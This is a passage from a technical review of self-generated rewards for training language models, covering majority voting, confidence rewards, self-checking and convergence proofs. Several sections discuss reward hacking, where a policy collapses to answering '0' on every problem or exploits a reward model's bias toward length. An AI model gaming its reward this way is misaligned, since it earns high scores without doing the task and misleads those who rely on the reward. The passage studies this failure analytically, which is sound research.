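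Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. More sophisticated ways of combining votes may not help much, since the ones in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel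 and a simulated panel of independent judges.

Rollouts from a single model have even fewer sources of difference, since they share the same training and parameters. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate solutions from one model, Qwen3-235B. Letting a single model score its own candidates was barely better than a simple vote among them, and on one benchmark it was worse. Agreement between different models was a much better way to choose. The experiments chose answers without training on them, but a majority-vote reward depends on the same choice.

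### Checking can be easier than solving

A model may also be able to answer a question that its first attempts get wrong. The question about 360 already determines the answer, 24, so a model that gets it wrong may need more computation rather than more facts. But no amount of reasoning will produce a historical date that training never supplied.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain by checking its own work. Let $f$ be the model that writes responses, $g$ the model that checks them and $J$ the average accuracy. The generation-verification gap is

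$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $\hat{u}_g$ is the checker's score, $w$ turns the score into a weight, and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the distribution of responses after this reweighting. In the simplest version, $w$ discards every response below a threshold. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are right, and its own check accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted responses, $0.24/(0.24 + 0.28) \approx 46\%$ are right, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the check accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, the gap is zero.

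Majority voting fits this definition if the check accepts only rollouts that match the most frequent answer. The gap is the accuracy of the vote minus the accuracy of a single sample. Training on votes pushes the rollouts towards agreement, and the gap the model learns from falls to zero once they all agree.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 responses per question and having the model check each one. On grade-school and competition maths, models with more pre-training had larger gaps relative to their room for improvement, at least with the more stable ways of checking. Very small models had essentially no gap. On trivia from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen2-72B was right 41% of the time, but the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, although the rules make a finished grid easy to check. Qwen2-72B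 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its solutions raised this by 17 percentage points. The researchers suggest that even simple checking takes reasoning ability that the smaller models lack.

The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own filtered answers to grade-school problems, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts fell, possibly because the models could not recognise correct answers that they rarely produced.

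In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-training cannot create information the model lacks, but can make its existing knowledge easier to use. Computing the probability of a given response is straightforward, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be extremely hard. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 20%. It starts with method B the other 40% of the time and then continues in the same way nine times out of ten, which gives that solution a probability of 36%. Taking the most probable step each time leads to method A and misses the most probable solution. Sharpening, which moves probability towards responses the model already rates highly, can make that solution the default.

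Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Sampling 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and further training on responses selected this way also improved performance. The theory assumes that scores from a frozen copy of the starting model track quality, and it does not show that the most probable response is correct.

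Reasoning steps can contain further clues to correctness. Zhang, Yao and their co-authors sampled several responses to a problem and measured how strongly the model favoured each candidate answer after each step. Correct responses tended to settle on their final answer early, while wrong ones wavered for longer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with a reward based on this pattern scored 51.2% on MATH500, against 51.8% when trained using GRPO with labels. This is good evidence that internal signals can be more informative than a vote. But the reward still has a degenerate optimum, because if the model answers "0" in every rollout, there is no other answer to waver towards. The researchers added an exploration bonus because falling diversity would make the comparison between answers less meaningful.

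Self-checking, sharpening and step-by-step signals are all consistent with the second premise, since changing the answer key would not change any of their scores. But they give reason to doubt the pessimistic conclusion that people often draw from this premise, because the starting model may contain a good deal of usable information about the truth, more on problems it can work out than on facts it never learned.

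### Whether training reaches the fixed answer

A reward can have an optimum that training never reaches. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, not whole policies. If six of eight rollouts agree on the right answer, one gives another number and one answers "0", the "0" rollout receives an advantage of $-1.73$. Training then pushes the policy away from "0", even though answering "0" to every question would earn more reward.

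Training can reinforce a default answer when the model's other answers disagree. If two of eight rollouts end in "0" and the other six all give different answers, "0" wins the vote and receives $+1.73$, while each of the others receives $-0.58$, including any that is correct. Because the same parameters produce every answer, a habit rewarded on hard problems may spread to easier ones. This would fit Shafayat and colleagues' view that collapse comes sooner on harder data, where consistency is easier to learn than the task. They saw an earlier decline on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult maths problems, than on the easier MATH training set. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, they saw no reward hacking in three passes through the data.

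Other runs ended at a harmless optimum. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its sampled answers to nearly every problem came to agree, and the vote reward approached its maximum while accuracy stayed high. With so little disagreement left, the reward gave the model almost no reason to change further. The researchers conjecture that a large dataset is more dangerous because new problems keep pushing the model to become consistent. A convergence theorem by He and colleagues likewise predicts that, under certain assumptions, the model settles on its initial majority answer to each problem rather than one answer shared by all. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the data and the model, and the existence of the fixed-answer optimum does not establish it.

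### A fixed reward model and a moving vote

Reward hacking also occurs with rewards that do not change during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model has flaws, such as overrating long answers, and a policy trained against it for long enough may exploit them. This is known as over-optimisation.

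The flaws in a fixed reward model do not change during training. A response that it overrates at step 1,000 would have received the same score at step 1, and developers can collect such responses, ask people to judge them and retrain the reward model. However, a fixed reward can still become less useful. Song and colleagues found that the gap for a given checker shrank as the model writing the responses became more capable, presumably because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

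When a majority vote over the policy's own answers sets the reward, the reward changes as the policy learns. On a question with two possible answers, an answer that the policy gives 60% of the time wins a vote of 15 samples about 79% of the time. At 70% it wins 95% of the time, and at 80% more than 99%. Each win makes the policy give that answer more often, so the next win is more likely, whether or not the answer is right. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes the same process in models that reward their own answers, where a confidently wrong model may reward its mistake and so reinforce it.

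This feedback also makes errors hard to undo. If the right answer falls to one rollout in a thousand, only about 3% of groups of 32 rollouts contain it. Even then, it almost always loses the vote and is penalised. A fixed reward that scored the right answer highest would still do so however rare that answer became.

Shafayat and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of letting the reward change during training. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on every training problem, stored the winning answers as labels and trained the model against them. Like fresh votes, these labels were made without the answer key, and they kept all the starting model's majority errors. But answering "0" to everything would now earn a reward only on problems whose stored label was "0". Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was comparable. The comparison covers only one model, but it suggests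 that the instability comes largely from letting the policy keep changing its labels, not just from their initial errors.

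## How repeated voting concentrates a model on its first preference

When a policy supplies both the answers and the votes, each win for an answer makes its next win more likely. He et al. showed that, under certain assumptions, a policy that keeps voting on the same problem ends up giving its initial majority answer every time, whether or not that answer is correct. Their derivation begins with a single update in which the votes stay fixed.

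### One full update

The derivation uses a standard objective that trades reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For a prompt $x$, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

If the reward does not change, the best policy has a known closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

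Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Under a majority-vote reward, $r$ is 1 for responses that end in the winning answer and 0 for all others. The formula therefore multiplies the weight of every winning response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. If $p$ is the total probability of the winning answer before the update and $p^*$ its probability afterwards, then

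$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probabilities of all other answers shrink by the same factor, so a correct answer ranked second loses probability at the same rate as a careless error ranked tenth.

Suppose, in the problem about the divisors of 360, that the policy gives the wrong answer 6 in 40% of its rollouts and the correct answer 24 in 35%. The other 25% is spread over various wrong answers. With $\beta = 1$, each full update multiplies the odds of 6 by $e \approx 2.72$. If the group of rollouts is large enough for 6 to win every vote, the shares change as follows:

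| Full updates | Answer 6 (wrong) | Answer 24 (correct) | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The wrong answer, 6, started only five percentage points ahead. If the correct answer, 24, had started at 40% and 6 at 35%, the same three updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%.

In the table, the current policy becomes the new reference before each update, as in He and colleagues' derivation. The penalty then limits how far each update moves the model but not how far it moves in total, and $k$ full updates multiply the odds of the winning answer by $e^{k/\beta}$. A penalty tied to the starting model would keep the probability of the answer 6 at 64% for as long as 6 kept winning the vote.

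Actual training takes one or a few gradient steps per vote and covers only part of the distance to $\pi^*$. This matters because the KL penalties used in practice are weak. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$ in *No Free Lunch*, for which $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $10^{87}$, so a full update would eliminate every losing answer at once. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs. When the penalty is this weak or absent, the learning rate affects how quickly the majority answer takes over far more than $\beta$ does.

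### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues concerns a process that repeats three steps on one prompt: sample a group of rollouts, find the majority answer, and update the policy once towards it. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Stable majority:** the same answer wins every vote.
- **Effective learning:** the probability of that answer increases at every step.

It concludes that the probability $p_k$ after $k$ steps converges geometrically to 1 at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. This means the gap $1 - p_k$ shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

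These two assumptions are not enough. A probability that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on, with each increase half the size of the last, rises at every step and never passes 50%. The proof in the paper's appendix replaces the second assumption with a stronger one. It defines the step efficiency $\eta_k$ as the fraction of the distance to the full update that step $k$ covers, and requires this fraction never to fall below some positive minimum, $\eta_{\min}$. With $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$ and $\varepsilon_k = 1 - p_k$, the gap then changes according to

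$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \varepsilon_k \left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

The stronger assumption does give geometric convergence, although one inequality in the written proof runs the wrong way. The proof bounds the factor in brackets by $1 - \eta_{\min}(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, a value that the factor only approaches as $p_k$ nears 1. At smaller values of $p_k$ the factor can be larger, which means slower progress. The repair is simple. Since $p_k$ never falls below its starting value $p_0$, the factor is never more than

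$$1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}$$

This is below 1, so the convergence is geometric, at a guaranteed rate that depends on how popular the majority answer was at the start. In the table above, successive full updates multiply the gap by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41. The factor approaches $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, the rate in the theorem, only as the gap closes. If each step went a tenth of the way, the answer 6 would need about 38 steps to reach 93%, instead of the three that full updates need.

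Ordinary policy-gradient training may not satisfy the stronger assumption either. Suppose a policy has two possible answers and one adjustable score that decides between them. For small steps, plain gradient ascent on the average reward raises the majority answer's probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. Close to certainty, almost every rollout agrees with the majority, which leaves little to learn from, so the step efficiency falls towards zero. The probability still tends to 1, but its distance from 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, much slower than geometric convergence. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, makes this idealised process faster but still not geometric, so the limit in Theorem 1 is more secure than the convergence rate.

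### How stable the majority is

He et al. checked their assumptions by training separately on four randomly chosen problems from MATH500, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The winning answers started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. Their share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. The winner did not change in any run. Between steps 20 and 50, the gap between the winner's share and 100% shrank by a factor of about 11 to 44. This is compatible with geometric convergence, but four runs of this length cannot rule out slower convergence.

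The majority is far more stable in a group of 1,024 rollouts than in a normal training group. Most experiments with majority voting use far fewer rollouts. He and colleagues use eight by default and consider that reasonably stable. With eight rollouts in the example above, 24 receives more votes than 6 about 36% of the time, and the two tie another 16% of the time. With 1,024 rollouts, 24 wins only about 3% of the time. When two answers are close, early votes in small groups can therefore push the policy towards either one, so chance partly determines which answer takes over. The theorem is a better guide to problems where the leading answer has a clear margin.

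The theorem also assumes that the model votes on the same problem repeatedly while nothing else changes its answers. In the standard setup of He and colleagues, one run passes once through about 17,000 problems, so the model votes on each problem only once. Any further concentration in that run must come from updates on other problems.

In a second check, He and colleagues took eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards according to those initial votes, and made 1,024 updates from the same rollouts. The vote reward reached its maximum of 1, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. They take the maximum reward as confirmation that training can reach the optimum in the formula. However, the formula covers only the answers to the training problems and gives no reason to expect total failure on other problems. Fixed votes alone can't explain the failure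 either, because the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on stored votes remained stable. One difference is that He and colleagues kept using the initial rollouts after the policy had changed a great deal.

### The limit fixes the answer, not the wording

Theorem 1 also describes the policy at the end of the process. If $\hat{a}_0$ is the initial majority answer, then

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \text{ ending in } \hat{a}_0} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \quad \text{if } y \text{ ends in } \hat{a}_0$$

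and zero for every other response. In this formula, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training. The limit is the original model with every response that gives a different answer removed and the rest scaled up.

He and colleagues call this a deterministic policy, although only the final answer is deterministic. Suppose the 40% of rollouts that end in 6 consist of 30% that factorise 360 first and 10% that list its divisors and miss most of them. In the limit, three quarters of the responses would factorise and one quarter would list divisors, the same ratio as before training, because every response that reaches the winning answer gets the same reward. If a real run under this reward also settles on one phrasing, or on very short responses, the theorem does not explain why.

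Zhang and colleagues had published a similar result nine months earlier in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Their Proposition 1 states that if the most frequent answer in a sample receives a reward of 1, gradient ascent makes the probability of the policy's most probable answer converge to 1. If that answer is wrong, the result is what they describe as reward hacking and this report calls error amplification on that problem.

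The two results agree on where the policy converges, but the earlier one gives no rate. It also ignores that the most probable answer can lose a vote, which happens often in small groups. The results differ more seriously in how they treat the penalty. Zhang and colleagues define their objective with a KL penalty towards the initial policy. If that penalty has any positive weight, the closed form above leaves some probability on the losing answers, so the preferred answer's probability cannot reach 1. Their proposition needs either no penalty or one whose reference is updated along with the policy.

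### A graded vote can raise accuracy before lowering it

EMPO's graded vote gives every answer some reward and popular answers more. He et al. show that, with many rollouts, a full update multiplies the weight of an answer with probability $p_a$ by $e^{p_a/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the first update increases the weight of the wrong answer 6 relative to the correct answer 24 by a factor of only $e^{0.40-0.35} \approx 1.05$, while both gain much more relative to rare answers.

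Suppose the remaining 25% in the example consists of ten wrong answers with 2.5% each, and $\beta$ is again 1. Over four full updates, the share of the correct answer goes from 35% to 36.8%, 37.6%, 37.1% and 34.7%, and it keeps falling after that. Accuracy improves at first because the two leading answers gain probability from the ten less common ones. It then declines because the leading wrong answer gains probability from the correct one. The internal reward rises at every step. Accuracy can thus rise and then fall on a single problem even though the same wrong answer is the most likely one throughout.

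### Confidence rewards and entropy

The theorem applies to majority voting. For confidence rewards, the closest results are three propositions by Zhang and colleagues in *No Free Lunch*, which concern policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Two of them rely on a formula for a "tabular softmax" policy, which has a separate adjustable score $\theta_a$ for every choice $a$ in every context. After a small update, the entropy changes by approximately

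$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the scores of already likely choices rise the most, and entropy then falls.

Proposition 1 covers token-level entropy, where the average reward is the negative of the policy entropy, so maximising the reward minimises the entropy. Proposition 2 covers self-certainty. Gradient ascent on self-certainty changes each choice's score in proportion to its probability minus its probability under a uniform distribution. This raises the scores of likely choices and lowers those of unlikely ones, so the covariance cannot be negative. Proposition 3 covers sequence log-probability averaged over tokens, and assumes natural policy gradient, which changes each score in proportion to its advantage. Responses with a higher log-probability get a higher reward, so the covariance is positive.

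The first two propositions do not quite describe GRPO, because they assume an optimiser that directly increases the reward as a function of the parameters, whereas GRPO treats the reward of a finished rollout as a fixed number. If responses were one token long, every rollout for a prompt would have the same token-level entropy reward, since that reward depends on the distribution, not the token drawn from it. All advantages would be zero and GRPO would change nothing, although direct optimisation would lower the entropy. In longer responses, GRPO can favour early tokens that lead to confident continuations, an effect the propositions do not cover.

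Proposition 3 also has a gap when responses differ in length. In the earlier example, the 100-token response was more likely as a whole than the 300-token one, but the longer response had the higher average reward. If these were the only two responses, the covariance would be negative, and the entropy over whole responses would increase at first.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues saw policy entropy fall steadily with all three rewards, and the entropy and reward curves followed nearly the same course. These results support the general claim better than the proofs do, because a language model shares its parameters across all contexts.

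He and colleagues try to bring voting and confidence under one formula:

$$r(x,y) = \psi\Big(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{H}(q^i, \pi_\theta^i)\Big), \qquad \mathbb{H}(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log \pi(v)$$

The set $I$ contains either the token positions in a response or just its final answer. For each element of $I$, the cross-entropy $\mathbb{H}$ compares the model's distribution $\pi_\theta^i$ with an "anchor" distribution $q^i$. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\psi$ is an increasing function. For self-certainty, the anchor is the uniform distribution and the sign is positive, so the reward grows as the model moves away from uniformity. For sequence log-probability, the anchor puts all its weight on the token the model generated and the sign is negative. Majority voting is a limiting case with infinitely many rollouts.

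He and colleagues argue from this formula that every reward with a negative sign is higher for a more probable response. If two responses differ in reward by $\Delta$, a full update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and the more probable response still has the higher reward at the next update. Their argument is a proof sketch and leaves out self-certainty, for which a more probable response need not have a higher reward. Token-level entropy is also an exception, despite its negative sign, because two responses that differ only in the last token get the same reward even if one of those tokens is nine times as likely as the other. The formula gives a common description of the rewards, but it does not extend Theorem 1 to all of them.

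### Sharpening answers and sharpening responses

Voting and confidence rewards can also concentrate the same model on different answers. With the summed log-probability as reward and $\beta = 1$, a full update squares the probability of each response and rescales the results. Repeated updates turn a 2 to 1 ratio between two responses into 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1. Unlike voting, this reward eventually concentrates the model on a single wording.

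Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reaching the correct answer, split evenly among five differently worded responses, and a 40% chance of giving a single wrong response. A vote over many rollouts picks the correct answer, and training on that vote raises its share. Under the log-probability reward, the correct answer instead falls from 60% to 31% after one full update and to 4% after two, because each correct response is less likely than the wrong one. The claim that internal rewards strengthen what a model already prefers is therefore incomplete without specifying whether the preference is for an answer or for an exact response.

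### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

The 25 single-problem runs by He and colleagues followed a confidence reward in practice. They rewarded average log-probability per token, not agreement, and used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than GRPO. Each run trained on its one problem for 100 epochs, with eight rollouts to estimate the average reward. The researchers compared the model's default answer with the correctness of the highest-reward rollout and describe four patterns:

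| Default answer over training | Highest-reward rollout |
|---|---|
| Right throughout | Correct throughout |
| Wrong throughout | Wrong nearly all the time |
| Wrong, then right (2 problems) | Usually correct |
| Right, then wrong (1 problem) | Alternated between correct and wrong |

Confidence in the default answer increased even on the three problems where that answer changed. He and colleagues conclude that training amplifies a model's preferences and does not correct its errors. The two improvements are compatible with this conclusion because a model's default answer may not be its most probable one, although to a user the model has corrected an error.

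Three changes in 25 problems is a rate of 12%, but with so few problems the true rate for this model could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The reward involved no voting, so the experiment supports the broader idea of sharpening but does not test Theorem 1. It also measured each model only on the problem it had trained on, so it does not show how the training affected other problems.

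## When wrong labels cancel out and when they add up

The convergence theorem models the votes on one problem and ignores the effect of training on other problems. If problems had no effect on each other, training on votes could raise single-sample accuracy no higher than the vote's initial accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that TTRL exceeded this limit. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64, the accuracy of the most frequent answer among 64 samples, from 66.4% to 85.2%, and average single-sample accuracy also ended above 66.4%. They argue that because each update combines many problems, wrong labels do lasting damage only if their errors push the model in the same direction.

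### One update from many problems

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the objective fastest. GRPO adds up the gradients of all $B$ prompts in a batch. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the update under a reward $r$ is

$$G(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(r), \qquad g_i(r) = \sum_{j} \hat{A}_{ij}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

where $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the advantage of rollout $j$ for prompt $i$. The majority-vote update $G_{\text{mv}}$ and the gold update $G_{\text{gold}}$ differ only through prompts whose majority answer is wrong.

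A prompt's own gradient has little influence on how the model later answers that prompt. Wilson and colleagues found that a small step along this gradient changed the model's output on the prompt less than twice as much as a step along another prompt's gradient did. In batches of 64 or more, the prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts that had at least one correct rollout. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

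Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\lambda$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which is at right angles to the gold update and changes the update's direction.

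Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection relative to the gold update, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp \rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}} \rVert$:

$$R_\perp^2 = q\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(qB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $q$ is the fraction of prompts whose majority answer is wrong, $s_e$ is the typical size of the misdirected error on one such prompt, and $s_g$ is the typical size of a prompt's gold gradient. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors on different prompts point in the same direction, with 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for gold gradients.

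If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) and the gold gradients share a direction, the misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, the misdirection levels off at $q\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. This is because a hundred equally long vectors in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times the length of one, while a hundred pointing the same way add up to a hundred times its length.

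For example, suppose 30% of majorities are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. The relative misdirection is then:

| Batch size | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Errors with a shared direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

### Gradients from five models

Proposition 2 holds for any set of vectors, but whether it helps majority voting depends on how closely the voting errors align in practice. To measure this alignment, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could compare different rewards on the same responses.

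Even two gold updates computed from different prompts are far from parallel, because most of each gradient is specific to its prompt. The researchers therefore split the prompts into two halves and measured three cosines between updates from opposite halves: vote against gold ($X$), gold against gold ($Y$) and vote against vote ($Z$). A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for opposite ones. The corrected cosine

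$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates how closely the vote and gold updates would agree in an unlimited batch. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
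| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

Every interval includes 1. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the lower end of the interval corresponds to an angle of about 9° between the two updates. For the smaller Llama model, the interval allows an angle of about 23°.

The voting errors also looked unrelated to one another. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between gold gradients was 0.022 for prompts where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The average alignment between voting errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

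These comparisons leave out prompts on which all 16 rollouts received the same gold reward, because they have no gold gradient. On some of them, no rollout is correct, so the vote can only reinforce a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues put the omitted prompts back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the relative misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was 0.985, and its interval still included 1. Errors on problems the model cannot solve therefore seem to cancel too, but they leave much more noise in a batch of ordinary size.

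### Random errors and errors with a common rule

Proposition 2 predicts that random mistakes in an answer key shrink the expected update without changing its direction, as long as each reward is more likely to be right than wrong. If each gold reward $r$ flips independently with probability $q$, its expected value becomes $(1-2q)\,r + q$. Subtracting the group average removes the constant $q$, so the expected update is $(1-2q)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. For example, flipping 20% of the rewards shrinks the expected update by 40%.

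Wilson and colleagues tested this on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For comparison, they flipped the same share of rewards, but only on the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so that every error favoured short responses. They also scored the responses with voting, confidence and a learned reward model.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
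|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote for the answer with the most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Intuitor (self-certainty) | – | 0.902 |
| Intuitor, controlled for response length | – | 0.969 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |

When the length rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the cosine fell to $-0.129$, so the update pointed partly away from the gold direction. Flipping only 10% by the same rule already lowered the cosine to 0.773, so the majority vote's low error rate alone cannot explain its good result.

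Confidence rewards and the reward model favour certain kinds of response on every prompt, so their errors share a direction. The effect was small on this model, where the cosine of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of only 11°. It was larger elsewhere, with Intuitor's cosine at 0.536 on Qwen2.5-7B before controlling for length, and between 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models even after controlling for it.

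Both the size of the errors and their alignment matter, as the formula for $R_\perp$ indicates. The alignment was 0.054 for the reward model and 0.043 for the 20% length rule, although the reward model's update was far closer to gold. Alignment alone therefore does not rank these rewards.

### Equal steps, unequal results

Two rewards can produce similar updates at every step and still lead to different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold rewards, using the same prompts in the same order and 256 prompts per step. After 20 steps, the majority-vote update delivered 98% of the gold update and pointed about 14° away from it. But maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with gold rewards. The gap in single-sample accuracy was much smaller, with gains of 23.7 percentage points from voting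 and 26.2 from gold rewards.

One possible reason is that errors build up over time. Across nine steps of the majority-vote run, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew roughly as $T^{0.59}$ over $T$ steps, slightly faster than the chance rate of $T^{0.54}$, which the researchers found by randomly reversing the sign of each step's error. Nine steps are too few to tell how large this effect would become in a run of several hundred.

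Voting still improved the majority answers to some problems outside the training data. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the majority answer was wrong on 66 before training, and 13 of these (20%) became right after 20 steps. When the same model was sampled twice, 7% of wrong majority answers became right in the second set. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were right before training became wrong.

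Wilson and colleagues note that they trained only one model, for 26 steps, and did not analyse the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15 of the majority-vote run. They also computed their cosines from raw gradients, which the optimiser rescales before it changes the parameters.

Shafayat and colleagues had found training on stored votes more stable. But when Wilson and colleagues relabelled the rollouts from step 20 with votes from the original model, the resulting update delivered only 63% of the gold update, even though nearly as many majorities were right (33% against 35%). Stored votes may therefore be safer over a long run but less useful at each step.

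### Learning from wrong answers

He and colleagues found an even more direct transfer between problems. They took six MATH500 problems on which the rollout with the highest confidence reward was mostly wrong, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs. The model's default answers to two other problems both went from wrong to right.

He et al. chose the same two test problems that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so the model may have been close to solving them already. Each run contained only one problem, so cancellation across a batch can't explain the improvement. Some part of the updates from a wrongly answered problem must have helped the model on other problems.

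In the run on 32 problems, accuracy on other problems rose although nearly every majority vote was wrong. This may be because wrong votes can still push the model in a direction that many problems share, as measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest. On prompts with a wrong majority, the average alignment between majority-vote gradients was 0.0093, higher than the 0.0066 between gold gradients on the same prompts.

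Much of the agreement between the vote and the answer key may come from format. Both give a reward of 0 to a response with no readable final answer. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model with the answer key, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps, while the share of training prompts whose majority answer was correct barely changed, from 34.4% to 34.8%. A model can learn to finish with a readable answer from any problem, even one with a wrong label. The comparison did not include a reward for format alone, so how much of the agreement comes from format is unknown.

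The 32-problem run also fits poorly with another prediction, by Wilson and colleagues, that errors add up when training returns to the same prompts. The run repeatedly trained on 32 wrongly labelled problems without visible harm elsewhere. He et al. attribute this to local overfitting, in which the model learns isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. In an ordinary 32-problem run, the KL divergence from the initial model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps, about half as much as with 512 problems. Unanimous votes also limit the damage because they give no learning signal.

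### Gains from random and wrong rewards

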